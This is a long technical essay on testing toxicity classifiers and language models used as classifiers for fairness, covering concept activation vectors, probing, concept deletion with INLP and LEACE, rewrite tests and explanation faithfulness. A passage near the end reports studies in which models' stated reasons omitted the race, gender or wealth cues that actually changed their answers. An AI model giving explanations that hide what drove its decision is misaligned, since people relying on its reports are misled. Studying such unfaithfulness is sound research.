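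If we apply the same random baselines to the four emotions, Civil moves ahead of Jigsaw on all four, and the three classifiers rank in the same order as on the challenge sets. This is encouraging but fragile, because the published baselines have only two decimal places. A standard deviation reported as 0.01 could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015, so the result could vary by a factor of three. Applying the baselines also doesn't explain the anger scores, where TweetEval is still far above Civil.

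For the challenge set, the tester can use a measure that depends only on how the sentences rank by logit, such as the chance that a random hateful sentence gets a higher logit than a random harmless one. Doubling all the logits does not change this measure.

Even on a common scale, the magnitude only partly measures sufficiency, because whether a concept decides the label also depends on how far an ordinary comment is from the threshold. A rise of 3 in the logit would flag a comment that starts at −2 but leave one that starts at −7 well below the threshold.

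Nejadgholi and colleagues warn against using their measures, which are relative, as absolute scores for testing a classifier. They also say that a good result does not show that a classifier is free of flaws, and that the measures apply only to concepts already known to matter for the label. The magnitude may be more useful for comparing groups within one classifier than for comparing classifiers, because a single classifier's toxicity logit has the same scale for every group.

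### From descriptions of groups to people's own stories

The 2023 study does not directly test the harm that motivates it. Its sentences either describe a group or protest such a description, so "I was humiliated and I'm furious about it" fits neither F2 nor F21. The researchers leave the study of the writer's own negative emotions to future work, and they also recommend building stronger challenge sets from real posts.

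The Reddit data could supply some of these. Gunturi and colleagues identified 1,312 counter-stories, 60% of which describe something that happened to the writer. A tester could use the counter-stories with negative wording as the harmless half of a challenge set, and stereotype posts with similar wording as the other half. Someone would have to check the selected posts by hand, because the labels came from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 86 of 100 sampled comments.

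### Which concepts lie behind the errors

*Concept-Based Interpretability for Toxicity Detection* (Garg, Singh and colleagues, 2025) examines a classifier's mistakes. The researchers trained a RoBERTa classifier on 36,000 comments from the Civil Comments dataset, half of them toxic. It classified 97.68% of 10,000 test comments correctly. They suspected that the 232 errors came from over-attribution, meaning that the classifier relies disproportionately on certain concepts. The concepts were five subtypes of toxicity: obscene, threat, insult, identity attack and sexual explicit.

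The researchers used the Concept Gradient, which needs a second model to predict the concepts. For this they used a copy of the classifier with a retrained last layer. It was 89.62% accurate on average, compared with 81.84% for logistic regression, a linear method. The researchers take the difference as support for their assumption that the concepts are not linear. The retraining may explain part of the difference, because it lets the last layer adjust its representation to the concepts. For two of the five concepts, the retrained model found only about half of the comments labeled with the concept, so its gradients for those two are less reliable.

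To connect the errors to particular words, the researchers asked a language model which words had caused each mistake. This produced 786 different words, which the language model sorted into eight groups, and the researchers kept five of them. For each group and concept, they computed a word-concept alignment score:

alignment = average of |CG(*x*)| over all comments *x* that contain a word from the group

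Here CG(*x*) is the concept's Concept Gradient for the comment. "Insult" had the highest score in the first group of words. In a group of mostly threatening words, "insult" and "obscene" had the two highest scores, and "threat" came third. Garg and colleagues concluded that the classifier relies too heavily on these two concepts, and then retrained it.

The vertical bars in the formula stand for the absolute value, which removes the sign. A concept that raises the toxicity logit by 0.1 in every comment gets an alignment of 0.1, and so does one that raises it by 0.1 in half of the comments and lowers it by 0.1 in the other half. Only the first consistently pushes comments towards the toxic label. A high alignment therefore shows that the output is sensitive to a concept, but not that the concept caused harmless comments to be flagged.

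The paper's signed scores fit the explanation poorly. For non-toxic comments, "insult" averaged −0.116 when the classifier was right and −0.038 when it was wrong. The other four concepts also had scores closer to zero for the misclassified comments. If excessive reliance on these concepts had caused the errors, we would expect the misclassified comments to have scores farther from zero.

The concept names may also be mixed up in part of the paper. In the training data, 49% of the comments count as insults and 33% as obscene. In the detailed results for the test data, these two percentages are swapped, and those for the other three concepts have also changed places. If the same mistake affected the alignment scores, they would be listed under the wrong concepts.

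A high alignment may also be appropriate, because the score covers every comment that contains the words, including real insults. To show over-attribution, the tester would need to compare the signed scores for the same words in abusive and harmless comments. If the concept "insult" raises the toxicity logit as strongly in "Stop calling her an idiot" as in "She is an idiot", the classifier is not using the context.

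## Checking the result by changing the text or the representation

A sensitivity is a slope, so it describes the effect of a tiny change in the representation. No edit could make "Muslims are grieving" a thousandth more negative, and a representation moved slightly along the CAV may not correspond to any sentence. Before reporting that a classifier uses sentiment unfairly, a tester should therefore measure the effect of larger changes, either by removing the concept from the representation and running the rest of the model, or by rewriting the comment and running the whole model.

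### A good probe is not evidence of use

A probe can show that a representation encodes a concept, but not that the model uses it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses the properties it encodes. They probed BERT for six properties, such as a word's part of speech, then removed each from the final representation and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Their probe recognised the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. Yet removing this information left BERT's word-prediction accuracy at 94%. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the property's importance for word prediction was only 0.09, although six properties are too few to rule out a connection.

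A probe may also respond to features that are only correlated with its concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a linear probe can rely partly on such features even when the concept's own features allow perfect accuracy. Training rewards distance between the boundary and the hardest examples, and using both kinds of feature can increase that distance. A sentiment probe trained on real comments would probably respond to insults too, since insults are mostly negative.

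### Deleting the concept

If a classifier needs a concept, deleting the concept should damage its answers. Elazar and colleagues call this test amnesic probing. They delete the concept with a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the representations.
2. Remove from every representation its component along the direction this classifier uses.
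3. Repeat with the altered representations until a new classifier does no better than always giving the most common answer.

The tester then passes the altered representations to the model's unchanged head. Step 2 is a projection. If *u* is the direction, with length 1, each representation *r* becomes

*r*′ = *r* − (*r* · *u*) *u*

A newer method, LEACE, removes a concept in one step. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that linear classifiers can predict a concept no better than a constant guess if and only if the average representation is the same with and without the concept. The method makes these averages equal while changing the representations as little as possible, measured by mean squared distance. It rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance, projects out the difference between the averages, and then undoes the rescaling. Developers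 also use such methods to repair classifiers, but when testing one, they leave its head unchanged.

A hypothetical toxicity classifier shows how deletion can mislead. It represents each comment with two numbers. The first is 10 for abusive comments and 0 for harmless ones, and the second is 8 for negative comments and 0 for neutral ones. The toxicity logit is the first number minus 5, so the classifier is always right and never uses sentiment. Half of the comments are abusive, and 80% of the abusive comments and 20% of the harmless ones are negative.

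Negative comments average (8, 8) and neutral ones average (2, 0). The difference is (6, 8), and dividing it by its length of 10 gives *u* = (0.6, 0.8). An abusive negative comment, (10, 8), has a component of 6 + 6.4 = 12.4 along *u*. Subtracting 12.4 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (2.56, −1.92), which lowers the logit from 5 to −2.44. The table shows the results for all four kinds of comment and the same calculation for LEACE.

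| Comment | Share of all comments | Representation | Logit | After projection | Logit | After LEACE | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive, negative | 40% | (10, 8) | 5 | (2.56, −1.92) | −2.44 | (7, 4) | 2 |
| Abusive, neutral | 10% | (10, 0) | 5 | (6.4, −4.8) | 1.4 | (13, 4) | 8 |
| Harmless, negative | 10% | (0, 8) | −5 | (−3.84, 2.88) | −8.84 | (−3, 4) | −8 |
| Harmless, neutral | 40% | (0, 0) | −5 | (0, 0) | −5 | (3, 4) | −2 |

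After the plain projection, the classifier misses most of the abuse, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 60%. A tester would wrongly conclude that the classifier had used sentiment. The direction *u* points partly along the abuse feature because most negative comments are abusive, so the projection also deletes some of that feature. LEACE does less damage here and leaves every decision correct, but the logit now depends on sentiment, which it did not before.

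Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in real classifiers. They trained RoBERTa classifiers on data in which the concept always had the same value, so it could not help predict the label. They then applied INLP and kept the heads unchanged. One task was to decide whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept was the presence of words such as "nobody" or "never". On this task, accuracy fell to chance whenever the concept and the label were correlated in the data that INLP used. On two sets of tweets, where the concepts were the author's gender and race, it fell below 60%. Amnesic probing would have led to the wrong conclusion that all three classifiers used the concept.

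They recommend trying a removal method on such a clean classifier first. For the toxicity model, the tester could fine-tune a second copy on comments that all have the same sentiment and apply the same deletion to it. If the copy loses as much accuracy as the original, the original's loss is not evidence that it uses sentiment.

Elazar and colleagues had proposed two other controls. One deletes the same number of random directions. Removing 264 directions that encoded a word's broad part of speech cut BERT's accuracy to 62%, while removing 264 random ones left it at 90%, so the part of speech clearly mattered. For grammatical relations between words, INLP removed 738 of the 768 directions. Accuracy fell to 7%, but removing 738 random directions also cut it to 12%, so most of the drop can't be attributed to losing information about those relations. The other control gives the model the correct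 value of the deleted property and retrains the next layer. If accuracy does not recover, the deletion removed something else too.

*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar comparison for LEACE. Its experiments erased negation, sentiment and logical entailment from BERT, with random erasure as a control. Eight of 11 checks confirmed that the erasure was specific to the intended concept. One of the other three was uninformative because the task was so easy that BERT got 96.3% right before the erasure.

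### When nothing changes after deletion

An unchanged output doesn't prove that the classifier can do without the concept, because deletion may leave some of the concept behind. In the LEACE column of the table, negative and neutral comments have the same average representation. But among the abusive comments, the first number is 7 for negative ones and 13 for neutral ones, so anyone who knows that a comment is abusive can still tell its sentiment perfectly from that number.

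He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that if a concept and a label are associated, no method can equalise the averages both overall and within each label without also destroying the linear information about the label. They confirmed this with images, including X-rays where the concept was the presence of a chest tube and the label was a collapsed lung. After LEACE, a classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

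Their alternative, TC-LEACE, equalises the averages only within each label. In the invented classifier, negative and neutral comments with the same label differ by (0, 8), so TC-LEACE changes only the second number. Every logit stays the same, as it should for a classifier that ignores sentiment. He and colleagues designed the method to protect privacy and tested it only on images, but it seems well suited to this test if the tester has comments labelled for both toxicity and sentiment.

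Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) address the damage differently in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*. Their method, SPLICE, deletes one concept while preserving the representation's covariance with a label the tester chooses. They tried to delete gender stereotypes about professions from language models while keeping facts about gender, such as a waitress being a woman. In Llama 2 7B, each additional unit on a scale of factual maleness originally multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 15.7. The factor was 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLICE, so SPLICE strengthened the factual signal instead of just preserving it.

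When deleting sentiment, it would make more sense to protect the profanity label than the toxicity label. If toxicity were protected, the gap between the average logits of toxic and harmless comments could not change with a linear head, even if the classifier relied entirely on sentiment.

### Pushing instead of deleting

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) argue in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* that the most serious problems affect deletion, not every change to a representation. They tested how BERT chooses between singular and plural verbs. Using separate probes, they measured each method's completeness (how fully it changes the intended property) and selectivity (how little it changes another property). Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two.

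In the last layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity, for a reliability of 0.46. AlterRep uses the same kind of linear classifiers but moves each representation to the other side of their boundaries, for instance from singular to plural. It scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity, for a reliability of 0.83. Linear changes of this kind were the most reliable in layers 10 to 12 of BERT, while nonlinear ones did better in earlier layers.

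Canby and colleagues explain the difference by noting that the subject of every English sentence is either singular or plural. A representation without grammatical number therefore matches no text, whereas changing a representation from singular to plural corresponds to replacing "boy" with "boys". The separate probes also weren't trained on representations without number, which may have lowered INLP's score. Text can be neutral in sentiment, so deleting sentiment may be less artificial, but changing a representation from negative to neutral is still closer to what an editor would do.

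They also object that earlier criticism was based on models fine-tuned for a task, while researchers often want to understand a pretrained model as it is. This objection does not apply when testing a toxicity classifier that is a fine-tuned RoBERTa like those Kumar and colleagues examined.

### Measuring an effect with rewritten text

Changing the text avoids the question of whether a representation is realistic. The tester takes a comment *x*, writes a version *x*′ that differs only in the concept, and runs both through the classifier. The causal effect of the concept is the average difference in output over *n* such pairs:

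effect = (1/*n*) Σᵢ [*f*(*x*ᵢ′) − *f*(*x*ᵢ)]

Adding sentences to random tweets, as Nejadgholi and colleagues did in 2022, is a simple version of this test.

For a fairness test, the tester computes the effect of sentiment separately for each group and compares the results. The output *f* should be the logit, because equal changes in the logit can produce unequal changes in probability.

Obtaining good pairs is the hard part. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) had crowd workers edit 2,299 restaurant reviews to change the opinion of one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) and keep everything else the same. For example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" could become a review with terrible lobster but the same decor and waiter. The result was 15,089 texts. Five workers judged what each text expressed about the aspects, and five rated it overall from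 one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, most of the workers agreed that the edit had achieved its goal.

The researchers then trained BERT to predict the overall rating. The table compares how much the human ratings and BERT's predictions rose when an edit changed an aspect from negative to positive.

| Aspect | Rise in human ratings (stars) | Rise in BERT's predictions (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
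| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two columns well aligned, but BERT gives service and ambiance noticeably more weight than people do. A toxicity dataset of this kind would help a tester apply the standard of proportion. If people rated both versions of each comment for toxicity, their ratings would show how much negative wording ought to matter, so the tester would not have to set a limit by judgment alone.

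### How explanation methods did against measured effects

Abraham and colleagues also checked whether explanation methods could predict these effects without seeing the edited reviews. One of their measures, cosine distance, is 0 if the predicted change in the class probabilities is in the right direction and 1 if it is at a right angle to the true change. For BERT classifying reviews from one to five stars, TCAV scored 1.00, the same as random guesses, and INLP scored 0.59. A simple matching method scored 0.61 by finding a different, unedited review with the desired opinions and subtracting the classifier's output for the original review from its output for the match.

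This is a poor result for TCAV, but the test did not suit the method well. The researchers trained each CAV to separate reviews that mention an aspect, favourably or not, from reviews that do not, so a CAV for "mentions the food" cannot distinguish better food from worse food. They also did not give the method the direction of each edit, and they used individual sensitivities instead of the TCAV score. A CAV made from negative minus neutral sentences has a definite direction, so it might do better, but this is not certain. A tester can check by comparing sensitivities with a few hundred rewritten pairs.

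In *LIBERTy*, a newer benchmark, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) question even human edits. They start from explicit rules about how concepts influence one another. In their job application dataset, gender influences education and work experience, which influence the candidate's quality. A program draws a value for each concept, and GPT-4o writes a personal statement from these values, an invented persona and a template. To produce the counterpart, the researchers change one concept, recalculate everything that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again with the same persona and template. The other two datasets are interviews with nurses about the risk of workplace violence and forum posts about symptoms. Together they contain 3,247 pairs of texts, which average over 300 words.

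The researchers used these pairs to evaluate explanations of five models. The table gives averages for four of the methods. A perfect method would have an error of 0. The last column shows how often a method correctly identifies which of two changes has the larger effect on a class's probability, so guessing would score about 0.5.

| Method | Error | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, using a model fine-tuned for the same task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
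| Matching, using predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Rewriting by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Deletion with LEACE (symptom posts only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

LEACE's scores come from the hardest dataset for rewriting, where rewriting scored 0.67 and 0.36, so the table doesn't show that deletion is worse. The best matching method had an advantage when explaining DeBERTa, because it compares texts using a similar, fine-tuned encoder. The method's error was 0.16 for DeBERTa and 0.48 for GPT-4o.

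The benchmark included CAVs only as part of ConceptSHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among several concepts. In the two examples the researchers show, ConceptSHAP correctly identified one of the three most influential concepts.

Earlier work on *CEBaB* found that rewriting by language models works better than matching. Toker and colleagues suggest that this is because *CEBaB*'s reference texts are edits, which language models imitate well. In their own data, changing a candidate's gender may also change their education, so an edit that changes only the gender can count as wrong.

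The right reference depends on the question. If the question is how outcomes would differ had a person belonged to another group, the reference must also include the changes that would follow from belonging to that group. The equal-weight standard concerns how the classifier treats the same comment with different wording, so everything else should stay fixed. For that purpose, a careful edit is the better reference, and the weak scores for rewriting in *LIBERTy* matter less.

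### When the score and the rewrite disagree

The invented classifier, which ignores sentiment, also shows how a TCAV score can contradict a rewrite test. If the tester computes the CAV from ordinary comments by subtracting the neutral average from the negative average, the CAV is (0.6, 0.8). The gradient of the logit is (1, 0) for every comment, so every sensitivity is 0.6 and the TCAV score is 1, the highest possible.

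An editor then replaces the negative wording in each comment with neutral wording but leaves the abuse in place. The second number drops from 8 to 0, while the first number and the logit don't change, so the measured effect of sentiment is 0.

In this example, the rewrite gives the right result. The CAV contains abuse as well as sentiment because most of the negative comments were abusive. With a real classifier, the tester can't look up which result is right, but can build a new CAV from the edited pairs. Here each pair differs by (0, 8), so the CAV becomes (0, 1) and every sensitivity is 0. If the score drops like this, the original example texts probably caused the high score. If the score stays high and people confirm that the rewrites changed only the sentiment, the tester should judge fairness by the rewrites, since they show how the classifier treats comments that people could actually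 post.

The opposite disagreement, a score near 0 with a large effect, has other likely causes. A CAV made from a plain average may contain so much of what all texts share that it hides the concept. The logit may also be flat near the original text and rise further away, so the slope misses a change that rewriting the whole sentence produces. To check, the tester can add the full difference between the negative and neutral averages to the representation, instead of taking a tiny step, and see how far the logit moves.

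### Rewrites that change too much

A rewrite test depends on well-chosen pairs of comments. Changing "Immigrants are disgusting" to "Immigrants are ordinary" changes the sentiment but also removes the insult, so the toxicity logit should fall a lot. If the tester instead changes "Immigrants are grieving" to "Immigrants are waiting", the sentiment changes but the comment is harmless before and after. The tester should keep these two kinds of pair separate, just as adjectives for condemnation should be kept separate from adjectives for misfortune.

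Longer comments are harder to edit cleanly. The *CEBaB* workers often had to change much of a review to reach their goal. In 176 cases, two edits of the same review had the same goal, and most of these pairs ended up within one star of each other. Some of the measured effect therefore depends on who did the editing, so a tester should get several rewrites of at least some comments.

Language models can quickly write pairs of comments, but a model asked for a calmer version of an angry comment may also correct the spelling, drop a swear word or shorten the text. A useful control is to have the same model paraphrase each comment without changing its sentiment. If paraphrasing changes the classifier's logit by 0.5 on average and the sentiment rewrite changes it by 0.6, most of the apparent effect of sentiment may come from the rewriting itself.

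Swapping the names of groups can also change what an adjective means, even when both sentences make sense. "Disabled people are weak" may be a clumsy statement about physical strength, but "Immigrants are weak" is hard to read as anything except contempt. People who don't know the classifier's scores should read every swapped sentence and remove the pairs that no longer make the same claim.

### Testing with only the outputs

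Many commercial classifiers return a score for a comment but give no access to their representations or gradients. This makes probes, TCAV and deletion impossible, but every test that changes the text still works. Toker and colleagues tested GPT-4o this way by changing the candidate's race in job applications. Its class probabilities shifted by a total of 0.42 on average, compared with 0.64 in the rules that generated the data. They attribute the smaller shift to training meant to reduce bias. The total counts changes in either direction, so random differences between two texts also raise it.

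If the service returns probabilities, the tester can convert them to logits, but rounding limits the precision. A reported probability of 0.01 may be anything from 0.005 to 0.015, which corresponds to logits from −5.3 to −4.2. The specification for the toxicity model allows the logit to change by only 0.2 when one group's name replaces another's, so such a score can't show whether the classifier passes. Near a probability of 0.5, rounding to two decimals shifts the logit by at most 0.02, so the tester can measure changes more precisely by placing the test sentences in borderline comments. If the service returns only a decision, the tester can count how often a rewrite reverses it, which also works best with borderline comments.

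If nobody can write good pairs, the tester can use matching instead. The tester finds real comments about the same group, with the same amount of profanity but different sentiment, and compares the classifier's outputs. This requires labels for group, profanity and sentiment, and any unlabelled difference between the comments can distort the result.

The table lists the checks by the question each can answer.

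| Question | Check | Access needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the representation contain the concept? | Train a probe to predict it | Representations | The probe succeeds although the classifier ignores the concept |
| Does the logit respond to a small move towards the concept? | Compute the sensitivity along a CAV | Representations and gradients | The CAV contains something else, such as abuse |
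| Does the classifier need the concept? | Delete it with INLP or LEACE and run the unchanged head | Representations and the layers after them | The deletion damages correlated features or leaves part of the concept behind |
| Does a large change in the concept alter the output? | Push the representation from negative to neutral | Representations and the layers after them | Other properties change too |
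| Does the sentiment of a comment affect its score equally for every group? | Rewrite the comment and compare the effects | Outputs | The rewrite changes more than the sentiment |
| Does the name of the group affect the score? | Replace one name with another | Outputs | The new sentence makes no sense or makes a different claim |
| Do similar real comments with different sentiment get different scores? | Match comments on their other properties | Outputs and labelled comments | The comments differ in a way nobody labelled |

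## Testing large language models used as classifiers

Many companies now send a large language model a prompt such as "Is the following comment toxic? Answer yes or no", followed by the comment, instead of training a classifier for each task. The model predicts the next token, so it produces one logit for every token in its vocabulary. It has no toxicity head, so the tester has to construct a toxicity logit from the token logits.

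### A question instead of a head

The closest substitute is the difference between the logits of the two answers:

*m* = *z*(yes) − *z*(no)

If "yes" has a logit of 3.1 and "no" has 1.9, *m* is 1.2. The sigmoid of *m* is 0.77, which is the probability of "yes" if the model had to choose between the two. Models often have separate tokens for "Yes" and "yes", so the tester should add up the probabilities of each answer's variants and use the logarithm of the ratio of the two sums. The same method works for guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to screen messages, often by answering "safe" or "unsafe".

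TCAV can be applied to any numeric output that has a gradient. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) applies CAVs to automatic graders of spoken language, which output a proficiency score instead of a class. It tests whether moving along a concept's direction changes the score. It multiplies each direction by the average length of the model's vectors at that layer, so that steps at different layers are comparable.

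The last layer, which the 2022 studies used, is a poor choice here, and earlier layers are more informative. A language model normalises its final vector and multiplies it by a fixed list of weights for each token, so the gradient of *m* is roughly the weights for "yes" minus the weights for "no" for every comment. The TCAV score is then close to 0 or 1, as with a linear head.

The tester also has to choose the token at which to measure the slope. RoBERTa's marker at the start of a text can draw on the whole text, but most large language models pass information only forwards. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". At the word "bar", the model has not yet processed the words that show which kind of bar is meant. Only the final token can draw on the whole prompt. *CogBias* (2026) and *Evaluate Bias without Manual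 Test Sets* (2025), which look for directions of bias in language models, take their vectors from that token at every layer. At an early layer, however, the final token may not yet carry information about the comment's sentiment. A slope of zero there would be uninformative, so the tester should also measure the slope at the comment's own tokens.

### The adapted procedure

For a prompt that asks for a one-word answer, the test could go as follows:

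1. Copy the exact prompt that the platform uses, including its definition of toxicity.
2. Run a few hundred comments through it and check that "yes" and "no" together get nearly all the probability. If the model often starts with a refusal or a remark, *m* compares two answers it would rarely give.
3. For each group, put "[group] are [negative word]" and "[group] are [neutral word]" into the prompt in place of the comment. At several layers, record the vector at the final token and the average vector over the sentence's own tokens.
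4. Subtract the neutral average from the negative average, separately for the two positions. Wenkmann and Garreau found this way of computing a CAV the most stable for a small language model too.
5. Put ordinary comments into the prompt and compute the gradient of *m*. Multiply it by the matching CAV at the final token, and at each of the comment's tokens, adding up the latter.
6. Do the same with a random concept and with profanity, to check that the test works with this prompt.
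7. Compare the groups' average slopes, resampling the words to get the margins of error.
8. Repeat the test with reworded prompts, including one that asks whether the comment is acceptable, so that "no" now means toxic. The slope should change its sign.
9. Add the whole difference from step 4 to the representations, and separately rewrite real comments, to see whether *m* moves as the slopes predict.

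In step 3, subtracting the averages may give a direction for "about to answer yes" instead of one for negative sentiment, because in the later layers the vector at the final token already contains much of the model's answer. To check, the tester can collect the same sentences' vectors under an unrelated instruction, such as counting the words, and see whether the slopes stay similar.

The tester must also choose the sentences without looking at the model's answers. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), which studies language models that grade texts, computes its bias directions only from pairs in which the biased version moved the score by more than a set threshold. This makes sense for finding the cause of a known failure, but a fairness test that chose its examples this way would probably find an effect.

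If the model reasons before it answers, the gradient no longer covers the whole decision. The model samples its reasoning one token at a time, and a tiny change in a representation usually doesn't change which tokens it samples. If the tester holds the reasoning fixed and computes the slope of *m* after it, the slope may be near zero even if sentiment shaped every sentence leading up to the conclusion, because a conclusion such as "so this comment attacks Muslims" practically settles the answer. Instead, the tester can add the whole difference to the comment's representations, let the model reason afresh many times, and compare how often it answers "yes" with and without the change.

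### Hiring decisions that depend on the prompt

Changing the prompt creates a new classifier, so a fair result for one prompt may not hold for another. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, showed this with hiring. They gave language models real résumés from information technology, changed only the details that signal race or gender, such as the name, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, and the results are averages over the four.

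Karvonen and Marks found that the four open models they tested treated Black and white job candidates almost equally when the prompt was short and plain. They then added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, as a real employer would. With Meta's details, the gap in interview rates for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Every gap favoured Black candidates over white ones or women over men. Removing every phrase about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

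Asking the three commercial models to reason first removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in this second test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. A tester could therefore have passed or failed the same model by changing one sentence in the prompt.

To reduce the gaps, Karvonen and Marks edited the open models' representations. They computed directions for race and gender from a separate set of artificial texts, as differences of means, after dividing each entry by its standard deviation. At every layer and token, they then replaced each vector *r* with

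*r*′ = *r* − (*r* · *u* − *b*) *u*

where *u* is the direction, with length 1, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along it. Suppose the averages are 3 for one group and 1 for the other. A vector at 3.4 then moves to 2, as does a vector at 0.8. Plain deletion would move both to 0, where neither group lies. This may be why deletion left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

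The edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in all cases and less than 1 point in most. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, although the directions came from texts without such clues. In settings that had shown no bias, it changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points, so it did not simply disrupt the decisions. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than half a point for Mistral Small and Gemma-2, but by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the two Gemma-3 models.

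This is good evidence that the models used information about race and gender, because changing it changed the decisions. But the study measured a preference between otherwise equal candidates, like the flat penalty in the Harvard case. It did not test whether the models gave, say, management experience the same weight for both groups. Testing that would take four versions of each résumé, with and without the experience for each group. The edit also covered only two races and two genders, and *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) warns that reducing one bias can make others worse.

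### Stated reasons and actual effects

A language model can also be asked whether it relied on sentiment, but its explanation may be wrong. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find coherent and understandable, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its answer. Karvonen and Marks found explanations that were plausible but unfaithful. Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés changed when the applicant's race or gender changed, but neither appeared in its reasoning.

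Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, developed a way to measure faithfulness. A second language model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question and writes versions in which one concept is missing or has another value. The model under test answers each version 50 times and explains its answers. The method then compares two numbers for each concept:

- its actual effect, which is how much the distribution of answers changes when the concept changes, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (0 means no change)
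- its stated effect, which is the share of explanations that present the concept as a reason

Faithfulness is the correlation between the two across concepts. Because each question has only a few concepts, the researchers estimated it with a statistical model that shares information between questions. They used 30 questions designed to bring out social bias and 30 from medical exams. The table gives the results with 90% credible intervals.

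| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap so much that the ranking is uncertain. Results for individual questions are more revealing. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asks which of them is generally incompetent. None of GPT-4o's explanations mentioned the men's wealth, which had an actual effect of 0.64, but all of them mentioned their tasks, which had an effect of 0.03.

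This was partly because GPT-4o was cautious. It almost always answered "undetermined" and cited the ambiguity of the question, but when the researchers removed the details about the men's wealth, it often picked the man who was asking for help. A moderation model could similarly treat any comment that names a group as sensitive while citing some other reason. Matton and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the models to avoid stereotypes, but it did not make the explanations more faithful and sometimes made them less so.

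The correlation is hard to interpret when no concept has much effect. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all three concepts in the bake-sale question had an effect of 0.03, yet its faithfulness on that question was 0.45. Because the effects are so similar, the 0.45 probably depends more on the other questions than on this one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether sentiment makes "toxic" more or less likely. For a fairness test, the signed change in *m*, calculated separately for each group, is the better measure of the actual effect.

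### Features from a sparse autoencoder

CAVs require a tester who knows which concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder proposes concepts itself. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a language model's vectors from a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero:

*z* = σ(*r* *W*₁ + *b*₁),  *r*′ = *z* *W*₂ + *b*₂

Here *r* is the original vector, *r*′ is the rebuilt one, and σ sets small values to zero. Each entry of *z* is a feature, and the matching row of *W*₂ is its direction. Another language model usually labels each feature, for example as "mentions of living rooms", based on texts in which the feature is active. The tester could search the labels for a negative sentiment feature and use its direction as the CAV.

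The *AxBench* benchmark compared such features with simpler directions for 500 concepts in two versions of Gemma 2. Its detection score is the AUC for recognising texts that contain the concept. Its steering score, from 0 to 2, rates the text a model writes when researchers push it towards the concept.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
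| Asking in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| Feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Features did much worse at detection when the researchers relied on the automatic labels, so bad labels explain much of the gap. Word counts alone reach 0.914, which means the benchmark's texts differ so much in vocabulary that detecting the concept takes little understanding.

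Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used 113 existing datasets to test whether probes built on sparse autoencoder features would help a researcher who already has five ordinary kinds of probe. In each case, they chose the probe that did best on validation data. A feature probe was the best for 14 of the datasets, but adding feature probes to the options slightly lowered the average test score. Feature probes also didn't help when there were few examples or the classes were unbalanced. When the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance in language, feature probes often did worse than logistic regression. This matters for a CAV made from template sentences, because it has to work on real comments.

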